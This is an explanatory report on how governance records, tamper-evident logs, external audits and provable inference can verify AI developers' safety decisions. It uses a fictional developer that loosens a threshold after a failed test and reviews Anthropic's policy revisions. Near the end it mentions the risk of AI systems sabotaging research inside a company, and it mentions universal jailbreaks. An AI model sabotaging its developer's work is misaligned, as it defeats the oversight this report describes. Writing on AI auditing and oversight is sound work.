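# What Governance Records and External Audits Can Verify About AI Developers' Safety Decisions

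## What outsiders need to verify about a developer's safety decisions

The companies that build the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Any such choice based on a judgement of risk is a safety decision, as is a decision to change the rules for making such choices. Companies keep governance records of these decisions, such as minutes, sign-off forms and log entries, which show who proposed, reviewed, approved, overrode or changed a decision, when, and on what evidence. Records that let someone reconstruct the history of a decision form an audit trail. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides.

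Outsiders mostly see a company's statements about its governance records and seldom see the records themselves. One proposed remedy is a governance audit, in which an independent body uses non-public evidence to examine how a company makes and carries out its safety decisions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not replace such audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

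### One sentence from a company

Suppose a company announces that its safety committee approved a new model before release, and an investor is considering buying a stake partly because of that announcement. What would the investor need to know?

When a developer says its safety committee approved a model for release, outsiders need to verify that the committee met and that the minutes were written that day, not later in response to a journalist's questions. They also need to know whether the committee had rejected the same model a month earlier, and who its members are. Approval means less if the members report to the executive who promised the launch date, or if the committee can only give advice. Outsiders also need to confirm that the test results came from the version that shipped, and that engineers met any conditions of approval, such as switching on a filter for questions about biological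 weapons. Even if all of this is in order, the committee may have misjudged the evidence.

These worries come down to five questions:

1. Authenticity: is the record genuine and unaltered?
2. Completeness: is anything missing that would change the picture?
3. Authority: did the people named have the power and the information to decide?
4. Adherence: did the company do what it recorded?
5. Soundness: was the decision a good one, given the evidence at the time?

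These questions need separate answers, rather than a single judgment about whether the company is honest, because a yes to any of them doesn't settle the next.

The US federal records rule 36 CFR 1236.10 (reproduced by FindLaw) requires agencies to have controls for authenticity, which protect records against unauthorized addition, deletion, alteration, use and concealment, and separate controls for reliability, which ensure that records give a full and accurate account of what happened. The rule does not bind AI companies, but the same distinction applies to their records. For example, a committee chair might write that the members reviewed all the test results when they only read a two-page summary. That record would be authentic, because the chair wrote it and nobody has changed it since, but its account of what the members reviewed would be false.

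Even genuine records may be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues call the task of confirming that a company has left out no relevant system, training run or governance process the "completeness problem", and they treat it as the core difficulty of the most demanding audits. The task is difficult because an auditor can examine a suspicious entry but not a missing one. The missing item may be a single dissenting memo or an entire model that never went before the committee, such as an internal research version with fewer safeguards than the public product.

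A genuine and complete file can still document a decision by people who lacked the authority, competence or information to make it. Financial auditors already check for the first two. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing the controls behind the financial reporting of companies listed in the United States, directs auditors to determine whether the person who performs a control has "the necessary authority and competence". A safety committee also needs information. If it can stop a launch but sees only the results that the product team chose to forward, its authority is mostly formal. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies in other high-risk industries separate the people who assess risk from the people who decide, which can help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

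Outsiders also need to verify that the company follows the committee's decision after the meeting. Under the same PCAOB standard, auditors test a control's design and operation separately, because a well-designed control may not run. A release gate, meaning a check or approval that a model must pass before the company releases it or uses it widely inside, offers no protection if somebody skips it. Brundage and colleagues note that a new tool, a looser filter threshold or a different routing rule can also materially change a system's risk while the underlying model stays the same. A company might therefore comply with the committee's approval on launch day but not a month later, without anyone having decided to depart from it.

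Soundness is the hardest of the five to verify. A company can follow its own framework and still release something dangerous, because the framework sets a threshold too high or the tests measure the wrong thing. Auditors compare a subject with criteria, and Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria. An auditor can therefore say with some confidence that a company followed its framework, but any judgment of whether the framework was good enough is closer to an expert opinion, and two competent experts may well disagree.

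A sensible decision does not guarantee an authentic record either, since a company may decide well and then backdate the form. But a negative answer to one question tends to make the others harder to answer. If someone forged the minutes, an outsider can learn very little from them about who had authority or what the company did next, and has to find other evidence.

### Records, disclosures, evaluations and audits

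People cite several kinds of documents as proof that a developer makes safety decisions responsibly. These documents differ in who produces them and who has seen the underlying evidence.

| | Who produces it | Who sees the evidence | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance record | Company staff, in the course of deciding | People inside the company, unless it shares the record or the law obliges it to | Staff and the board; outsiders only after checking it |
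| Public disclosure | The company | Usually the company alone | Anyone willing to take the company's word |
| Model evaluation | The company's own testers or an outside laboratory | The testers and the company | Anyone with a question about that model, in the version and settings the testers used |
| Internal audit | A unit inside the company that reports to the board | The unit, and the board through its reports | The board and management |
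| External governance audit | An independent outside body | The auditor, under a duty of confidentiality | Outsiders, for the claims and the period that the audit covers |

The vocabulary for outside scrutiny of AI is not settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, uses "third-party AI assessment" for nearly every arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. The broad term is convenient for surveying policy proposals, but it does not distinguish evaluating a model from auditing an organisation, which is the distinction that matters most here.

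A model evaluation is a set of tests on an AI system, for example to see whether it can write working exploit code or how easily a hostile user can get around its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes what outside testers do for its member firms. They check the developer's own tests, apply methods of their own choosing, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. The report explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and assessments of regulatory compliance. One kind of work it describes, the holistic review, still overlaps with auditing because it follows the developer's reasoning from test results to a conclusion about safety, which bears directly on whether a decision is sound. But a reviewer could find the reasoning excellent without knowing whether the committee ever read it or whether anyone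 could have stopped the launch.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company's risk from one part of it, such as a single well-tested model. Developers run many models and versions at once. An evaluation may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier system with broader permissions runs inside the company. An investor who took that finding as a verdict on the company would be wrong. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at governance and computing hardware as well as models, including who is responsible for what and what incentives document writers faced.

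Governance audits vary in breadth. A compliance review checks only whether the company follows its own safety framework, so it may not assess whether that framework is sound.

The Global Internal Audit Standards, as quoted in *Standards Update Mapping old to new*, hold that internal auditing works best when the function answers directly to the board. That protects internal auditors from the managers whose work they check, but it does not make them independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues judge internal audit, on its own, not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. This seems right, but an outside auditor can still build on the work after checking how objective, competent and systematic the internal auditors are. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other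 than past financial statements, sets out those checks.

### How sure the auditor is

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given to people who cannot check it themselves. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can offer assurance at two levels, and the reader can tell which from the wording of the conclusion.

With reasonable assurance, the auditor states a positive opinion. In the example, the auditor might write, "In our opinion, the company's statement that its safety committee approved the model before release is correct in all material respects." With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that they noticed nothing wrong, as in, "Based on the work we performed, we noticed nothing that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." How much this second statement means depends on how hard the auditor looked, so it is not equivalent to the first, though a hurried reader could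 miss the difference.

Limited assurance requires less work than reasonable assurance. To give limited assurance, the auditor considers the process by which the company prepared its statement, identifies where errors are likely and directs some procedures there. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the relevant internal controls and do more than ask the responsible staff whether those controls are in place. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, an auditor who gives limited assurance must tell readers that the level obtained is "substantially lower" than for reasonable assurance. The work should still raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", which is a low minimum. At either level, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

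The level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the model is. An auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Even reasonable assurance does not guarantee that the conclusion is correct. Financial auditing has long had what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but the auditor has agreed to do less than that. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for AI developers, partly to make clear how much an audit leaves untested.

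How much an audit leaves untested depends a good deal on management representations, which are formal statements of fact that people at the company make to the auditor. One example is "These are all the meetings at which the committee discussed the model." The auditor may test such a statement against other evidence or largely take it at face value, and the more an audit relies on untested statements, the less it adds to the company's own word. Financial auditors routinely collect written statements from management, including, as PCAOB's *AI 21* notes, on violations or possible violations of law. ("AI" here stands for auditing interpretation.) These statements count as evidence, but the PCAOB says in its standard on the subject that they are "not a substitute" for the audit procedures that a sound opinion needs. ISAE 3000 likewise requires an auditor to compare important representations with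 the other evidence and consider whether the person making them is likely to know the facts.

The main difficulty in verifying records of safety decisions is establishing that they are complete. An auditor can check the minutes of a meeting against the calendar, the test files and the memories of those who attended, but may have little evidence that nothing is missing beyond the company's assurance that it has handed everything over. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to request that assurance in writing. When an audit report concludes that the records are complete, readers therefore need to know whether the auditor searched for missing material or only asked the company whether there was any.

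### Who the outsiders are

Investors want to know whether a company's account of its own controls is true, because a false one can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a halted product. They usually rely on public statements and whatever the company agrees to show them before they buy. Someone investing a large sum has more power to bargain for this information than the owner of a few shares. Shareholders also have some legal rights to company records.

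To price the risk, insurers need information they can compare across developers, and they need developers to keep following their safety procedures for as long as the policy runs. They get information through the application for cover, and they can refuse to insure a company that answers badly. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms, and they expect audits to supply the standardized risk data that underwriters lack. That may be optimistic for catastrophic risks, which are novel and poorly understood, because an audit can show that a company follows its procedures without showing how often those procedures will fail.

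Customers, especially businesses and government agencies that build on a model, need to know that the system they receive is, and remains, the one the committee approved. They can test the product, which most investors never do, but they can't see the decision behind it any better than other outsiders can. If something goes wrong, a court may ask whether they were negligent to adopt the system, and a credible audit would help them show that they took reasonable care.

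Regulators need evidence strong enough to support enforcement. Where a statute allows it, they can demand documents that nobody else outside the company will see, but they often lack staff with the technical skill to interpret them. Governments have persistent trouble hiring and keeping such people, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision.

Members of the public may be harmed without having a contract with the developer, and they presumably care most about whether its safety decisions are sound. They normally have the least evidence to judge this, relying on company publications, journalism and whatever comes out in court. The audits that Brundage and colleagues envisage would narrow this gap but not close it. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary of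 its scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the auditor would attest is fair. Companies could also publish a version of the report that they, or the auditor at their request, had redacted. The public would then depend on the auditor both for the findings and for the judgement that nothing important was left out of the public version.

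## An audit trail for one release decision, built step by step

Larkmoor, a fictional AI developer, promises in its safety framework to hold back any model that completes at least 20% of 200 simulated break-ins to computer networks. Its new model, L3, completes 48 of them, or 24%. Larkmoor raises the threshold to 30%, releases L3 the next day and publishes a short summary. According to the summary, the framework permits release below 30%, L3 scored 24%, and the safety committee approved the release.

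All of that is true, and an investor who compared the summary with the current framework would find that they match. Now suppose Larkmoor's staff kept a log as they went.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Author and role | What the author recorded | Document version and evidence | Reviewer and approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 Jan, 10:02 | A. Osei, head of safety policy | Framework takes effect with a 20% threshold | Framework 2.0; expert memo E-11 | Reviewer: M. Duarte. Approver: K. Lindqvist, committee chair |
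| 2 | 3 Mar, 16:40 | M. Duarte, head of testing | L3, build rc2 (weights 9f41…c2), completes 48 of 200 tasks, or 24% | Framework 2.0; test run T-88 | Reviewer: J. Park, test engineer, who reran 20 tasks |
| 3 | 4 Mar, 09:15 | C. Nair, release manager | Release on hold, because 24% is above 20% | Framework 2.0; entry 2 | Approver: K. Lindqvist |
| 4 | 5 Mar, 11:30 | T. Brandt, head of product | Proposal to raise the threshold to 30%. Reason: free public tools already complete 26 of the tasks, so the score overstates the added danger | Draft 2.1; memo P-7 | Reviewer: M. Duarte |
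| 5 | 6 Mar, 15:05 | M. Duarte, head of testing | Dissent: without those 26 tasks, L3 completes 38 of 174, or 22%, which is still above 20% | Draft 2.1; T-88, rescored | None |
| 6 | 9 Mar, 17:50 | A. Osei, head of safety policy | Threshold changes from 20% to 30%, for the reason in entry 4 | Framework 2.1, replacing 2.0; memo P-7 | Reviewer: none. Approver: T. Brandt, acting committee chair |
| 7 | 10 Mar, 09:20 | C. Nair, release manager | Approval to release rc2 (weights 9f41…c2), because 24% is below 30% | Framework 2.1; entry 2 | Approver: safety committee, 3 votes to 1 (S. Ito against) |
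| 8 | 10 Mar, 14:00 | C. Nair, release manager | L3 goes on sale: build rc2 (weights 9f41…c2) | Entry 7 | Reviewer: J. Park, who compared the weights |

(Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The code beside them is a shortened identifier for the file that holds them.)

Anyone who reads the entries in order can see that L3 failed the test under the rule in force that day, and that the rule changed six days later. Brandt, who runs the product, proposed the change and then approved it while standing in as committee chair. Osei cited Brandt's memo as the reason but left out Duarte's recalculation, which answers the memo. A public change history for the framework, like those some developers keep, might include entries 1 and 6 but would probably omit the entries between them.

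The order matters because Larkmoor could have published the same three statements if it had raised the threshold in January, in response to a new study, and then tested L3 in March. Without the log, nobody outside the company could tell which sequence had occurred.

None of this proves bad faith. A threshold can be too low, and people tend to notice only when a model reaches it. Brandt also reasonably argues that a model adds little danger by doing what free software already does. But Duarte checked that argument and found that L3 still failed, which a reader can learn only because the log includes Duarte's objection even though it was overruled. An auditor might also ask both of them why nobody ran more tasks before changing the rule, since with only 200 tasks, luck alone could easily move the score by three percentage points in either direction.

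### Rules for the entries

Drug makers have had to keep such trails since 1997 under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* calls for secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when someone creates, modifies or deletes a record. At Larkmoor, the system's clock would supply the times, so Nair could not type them in. Later changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", so entry 6 has to give both the old and new thresholds, and version 2.0 of the framework has to stay readable.

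The rule also requires companies to limit access to authorised people and to check that each person has the authority to sign or alter a given record. Written policies must hold people responsible for what they sign. If staff signed through a shared "safety team" account, nobody could later identify the signer and ask what they had meant.

Gabriel Buta, writing on the blog of ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, ranks the audit-trail clause among the most under-implemented in its field. Many teams log only who changed what and when, and inspectors then find the gaps. Buta emphasizes most the word "secure" and the ban on obscuring earlier information. An AI developer could fail in the same way with a log that records "threshold updated, A. Osei, 9 March" but omits the value that Osei replaced.

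Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes, and the agency must be able to review and copy it. An AI developer would have to choose its own period. A sensible minimum might be the time the model remains usable by anyone, plus the period in which an injured person can sue. For a model whose weights anyone can download, that could mean keeping the trail indefinitely.

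Under Part 11, the system itself should also enforce the permitted sequence of steps where appropriate, which would have helped at Larkmoor. Larkmoor's system prevented Nair from releasing L3 without an approval under the current framework, but it allowed someone to change the framework between the test and the approval. A stricter system would hold each build to the version in force when testing began and apply a new threshold only to later builds. It would need to allow exceptions, with a named approver and a reason, or staff would get around the rule by relabelling rc2 as rc3 and testing it again.

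Larkmoor also needs separation of duties, the old accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve the same thing, although the drug rule's list of controls does not mention it. The log could reject entry 6 automatically, since Brandt also wrote entry 4. Software can compare the two names, but it can't detect that a different approver depends on Brandt for their job, so someone has to check the organisation chart as well. Separation of duties also means that the people who administer the log should not work for the executives whose decisions go into it.

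### How a fingerprint exposes a changed entry

A log built to these rules is still stored on the company's own computers. It protects reasonably well against an employee who quietly edits an entry, but much less against a chief executive who tells the database administrator to rewrite the entries for March. Cryptography can let outsiders detect the rewriting, though it cannot prevent it.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length code called its hash or fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. If someone changes "48 of 200" to "38 of 200" in entry 2, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

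A separate hash for each entry would expose an edit but not a deletion, because an entry and its hash can vanish together. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta dealt with a version of this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), where they proposed linking each timestamp to the ones before it. Applied to Larkmoor's log, the link is a hash chain:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

H is the hash function, record_i is entry number i, and the two bars mean "joined end to end". The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The computer joins h_0 to entry 1 and hashes the result to get h_1. It then joins h_1 to entry 2 and hashes that to get h_2, and so on up to h_8. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry so far and on their order.

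Suppose Larkmoor deletes Duarte's dissent in September. Entry 6 now follows entry 4, so every value in the chain changes from that point on. Anyone who has kept h_8 since March can recompute the chain from the entries Larkmoor now presents and will get a different final value.

Larkmoor can also recompute the whole chain in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will look valid to anyone who has not kept h_8. A tamper-evident log therefore makes later changes detectable only to people who hold an earlier fingerprint. Larkmoor has to send its latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as a regulator or auditor, or publish it in a newspaper advertisement. It has to do this often, because entries made since the last fingerprint went out can still be edited without detection. If Larkmoor sent one on the first of each month, it could rewrite the entire episode from test to release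 before any outsider held a fingerprint that covered it.

Hashes do not identify an author either, so Duarte would add a digital signature, made with a secret key, that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature shows only that somebody with Duarte's secret key signed the entry, so Larkmoor's administrators should not hold copies of everyone's secret keys.

### Proving one entry without handing over the log

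A hash chain is awkward for checking a single entry. If Duarte wants to prove to a regulator that the dissent is in the log, the regulator has to check every later entry up to the last fingerprint held outside the company. In a real log, there could be thousands of these entries, most of them confidential and unrelated to the dissent.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the computer first hashes each one. It then joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result, and does the same for 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this step gives two hashes, then one. That last hash, called the root, serves as the fingerprint of the whole log.

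To prove that the dissent is in the log, Duarte gives the regulator entry 5 and three hashes: the hash of entry 6, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The regulator hashes entry 5 and combines the result with the three hashes in that order to compute the root. If this root matches the one Larkmoor published in March, the regulator has confirmed that entry 5 was in the log without reading any other entry.

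Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,000 entries needs about 10 hashes, because ten doublings of a single entry make 1,024. At 32 bytes each, that is some 320 bytes. A million entries need about 20 hashes. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed a tree of this kind for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They reported that proving an event was present in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a classic hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their prototype.

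The root changes with every new entry. By December, Larkmoor's log has 1,000 entries and a different root from March's. A consistency proof is a short list of intermediate hashes from which a checker can compute both roots, and so confirm that the December log begins with March's eight entries in the same order. Certificate Transparency applies this method to public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. RFC 9162, an experimental specification, describes its second version. The owner of a web address can search the logs for certificates that nobody in their organisation requested.

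### Two logs for two audiences

Larkmoor could still cheat by keeping two logs. It might show the regulator a log that contains Duarte's dissent and show investors one that omits it. Each log would have its own root and valid consistency proofs, so neither audience could detect the problem from what it had received.

The remedy is for people outside the company to compare roots. If the regulator and an investor hold different roots that Larkmoor signed for the same date, the signatures prove that Larkmoor presented different versions of the log. Investors and regulators rarely compare roots themselves, so it helps to appoint witnesses. A witness is an organisation, independent of Larkmoor and of the other witnesses, that receives each new root, checks that it is consistent with the last one, signs it and publishes it. Witnesses see only hashes, so a competitor or a university could do the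 job without learning any secrets.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, now has a general design for such logs, called SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and uses the term "equivocation" for showing conflicting logs. Whoever makes a statement signs it and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which anyone can verify later without contacting the service. The paper compares this process to using a notary. The design is intended for software suppliers, but the paper's examples of what people might register include release approvals and deployment records.

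Birkholz and colleagues require receipts to support proof that a statement is in the log, but make support for consistency proofs optional. A customer or regulator relying on such a service would need to ask whether it provides consistency proofs.

Birkholz and colleagues published the standard in June 2026 as RFC 9943, and the IETF's July 2026 slides date the companion standard for receipts, RFC 9942, to 30 June. A standard way for software to communicate with a transparency service was still with the editors in late November, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's document list. The list also includes dozens of related drafts from individuals, and several come close to Larkmoor's problem, judging by their titles: one would bind software releases to the decisions behind them, another covers evaluation criteria fixed before a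 test run, and a third ties released model weights to the model running on a server. Anybody can submit a draft, so these show interest more than agreement. For now, a developer could buy or build the log from standard parts but would have to invent its own format for a safety decision.

### Logging something secret

Larkmoor won't want to publish entry 2 in full, because the test results describe which break-ins its model can carry out. It could publish only hashes in the log and keep the entries private. But a plain hash can reveal a short or predictable entry. A journalist who knows the format of entry 7 can find out whether it records an approval or a rejection by hashing both versions and checking which one matches the published hash.

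A commitment closes that gap with a random number. Larkmoor picks a long random value r and publishes

c = H(r || record)

while keeping r and the record private. The journalist can no longer test guesses, because each guess would have to include the right r, and there are far too many possibilities to try. When an auditor arrives, Larkmoor hands over r and the record. The auditor joins them, hashes the result and compares it with c. Larkmoor cannot substitute a more flattering record, since it would have to find a different input with the same hash. If every entry has its own random value, Larkmoor can open one commitment without exposing the rest.

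The public also gets a little information, because anyone can count the commitments and see when they were entered. A burst of entries in the week before a launch might prompt questions. If Larkmoor opens seven of its eight commitments to the auditor and reports that it has lost the other one, the auditor knows that a record is missing, which is important even though its contents are unknown.

Larkmoor could also misuse commitments by logging two before the committee meets, one to a memo recommending release and one to a memo recommending delay. Once the outcome is known, it could open the memo that makes it look wise and never mention the other. An auditor who opens only the entries the company selects would miss this, so the auditor needs the right to open any entry.

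### What a perfect log leaves open

A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time. If a witness signed Larkmoor's root on the evening of 10 March, the company cannot write an approval in July and pass it off as part of that log. But the signature does not show that Brandt wrote the approval that day rather than in February, before the test. An auditor can therefore use timestamps to detect a backdated approval, but not a decision made before the test, which is arguably the more worrying failure for a safety committee.

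An author can narrow the gap by including something nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's value from a public random-number service. The finished entry must then date from after that value appeared. The hash chain has a similar effect, since nobody can compute h_6 before entry 5 exists. Neither technique shows when Brandt settled on 30%, because Brandt could write the argument in February and add the random number on the day of the entry.

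A log also doesn't make its entries true. If Duarte's team had run the test incorrectly, or typed 24% when L3 scored 42%, the chain would preserve the wrong figure unchanged. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." That accountability is useful because someone can be questioned under oath about a false entry with a name, a signature and a time on it, and some people will hesitate before signing one. But an auditor still has to check the test files to find out what L3 scored.

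The largest gap is between what people decide and what they record. Three members of the committee might settle the matter over dinner and log only the vote. Larkmoor might run a more dangerous model inside the company and never open a log for it. A tamper-evident log protects an entry only after its fingerprint has been sent outside the company. SCITT lets issuers of statements agree on a shared identifier for a product, so that a reader can gather every registered statement about it. That collection would omit any entry that Larkmoor never registered or registered under another identifier.

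Website certificates offer a partial answer. Major browsers reject new public certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is almost unusable. An AI developer could similarly set its servers to refuse any model whose weights lack a receipt for a logged approval. That would make it hard to release a model with no log entry, but it wouldn't make anyone record a dissent, and it would depend on servers that Larkmoor controls.

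### From the record to the running model

Entries 2, 7 and 8 all identify L3 by a hash of its weights. An auditor inside the company can hash the file on a server and check that it matches. A customer who sends questions to L3 over the internet can't do this, because they receive only text. Larkmoor might have obtained approval for rc2 but be serving rc3, or be sending half its traffic to a cheaper model. A good answer is weak evidence that it came from the approved model, because many models give good answers.

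The customer therefore needs evidence that ties a reply to a particular set of weights. FAR.AI, a research organisation, held a workshop on the subject with the Center for AI Safety in May 2026, and its *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes several ways to get such evidence. One is to rerun a logged request and check whether the output matches. This is difficult because adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics processor can change the result slightly, but one researcher presented a prototype that handles this.

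Another method, confidential computing, uses chips that can attest to the software and model they have loaded. The verifier must trust the chip's maker and how it manages its keys, and current versions give limited protection against physical attacks on the hardware. FAR.AI also reports that current versions are not yet practical for running the largest models at scale.

The remaining method is a cryptographic proof that the computation took place as described. It doesn't require trust in the chip, but until recently it took too much computation to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of existing systems at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and proposes replacing the full proof with a sampling-based check that takes less computation.

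Anthropic made considerable progress on the full proof in November 2026. The company had publicly promised to build a prototype, and its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one called FlashProve, developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a compact proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the calculation's secret inputs, which here are the model's weights.

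*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the system works in two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. For Llama 4 Maverick, the openly available 400-billion-parameter model that Anthropic used for testing, this took about 39 minutes and covered roughly 16 million requests. Then, for each request, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced the output. The customer can check the proof against the commitment, input and output on an ordinary processor.

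Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) takes up about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. Generating proofs uses about 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model. The headline speed is 110 tokens a second on a single processor, but this counts all the text in a request, and the prover reaches it by working on 24 requests together for nearly four minutes. Razzaq reports about 17 tokens a second when the prover handles one request at a time.

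These computing requirements would rule out proving every reply at a busy commercial service. They matter less for an audit, because the provider generates the proof after the reply. An auditor could pick past requests at random and demand proofs for only those. A provider that had secretly substituted another model could not produce them.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) notes that the FlashProve prototype works with at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than commercial models accept, and that each proof in the tests verified a single output token. The prototype also requires a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Commercial services usually add some randomness when picking tokens, so the current prototype could not verify most of their output.

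The proof system needs checking too. The team used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to show among other things that a provider cannot make the protocol accept a false claim. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, and its results matched the fast checker's on every test. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic will not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and someone still has to review the Lean statements by hand.

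If these problems were solved and Larkmoor used such a system for L3, a customer could establish that a particular reply came from the weights behind a particular commitment. The customer could connect the reply to the committee's decision only if Larkmoor had also recorded that commitment in entries 2 and 7, so that the tested, approved and running models shared one identifier. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and an auditor who saw the identifier change would know when to withdraw an opinion about L3.

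A matching identifier would still give the customer no information about the filters and other software around the weights. Larkmoor could switch off the filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins, and every proof would remain valid. The proofs also cover only the models whose weights Larkmoor has committed to.

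## Self-published records at Anthropic and xAI

Real developers tend to publish a rule and later a new rule with a reason, which is closer to Larkmoor's first and sixth entries than to its full log. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long published records of this kind. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes a different kind of record, the instructions it gives its chatbot, Grok.

### Nine versions of one policy

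Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised the policy eight times. The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ends with a change log. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as current.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Marked-up comparison on the policy page |
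|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; less detailed rules on how to test | No |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; threshold for AI research split in two | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | No |
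| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded threshold for AI research; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports | Yes |

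Anthropic voluntarily keeps older versions of its rules online, so anyone can look up the rule that applied on a given day. The US drug regulator requires the companies it supervises to do the same.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. But the change log does not record that these steps took place for any particular revision, so readers cannot learn from it when the board met, how it voted or whether the Trust had doubts.

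The chief executive and the Officer, who propose changes to the rules, also normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. A risk report is the company's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. The board's approval is the main safeguard against abuse of this dual role, and outsiders have no direct evidence of that approval.

Anthropic has published some unflattering findings about itself. When it issued version 2.0 of its policy, it reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, extended the interval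 between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement.

Anthropic's stated reason for the longer interval is sensible enough. It found that the three-month schedule pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Still, the company itself identified the failures, judged them harmless and then relaxed the rules it had broken. Its admissions are good evidence that the lapses happened, since a company has little reason to invent them, but weaker evidence that there were no others.

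The company's accounts of a single revision can also differ. In the change log for version 2.1, Anthropic states that it has decided not to keep a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it develops models at the level below. The policy page's note on version 2.1 describes the new thresholds and a new promise to re-examine them, but omits the abandoned commitment, which was the only promise the update withdrew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also has a section on recent policy changes, which gives readers a third account to compare.

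### The May 2025 change to security

In version 2, Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 Security Standard specified, among other things, which kinds of attackers the company had to be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means staff working for a very capable government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's policy page described this as "a minor revision" to a footnote.

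The change log gives two reasons. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the filters) than through theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal a model, so employees did not change the level of risk much. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic feared that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

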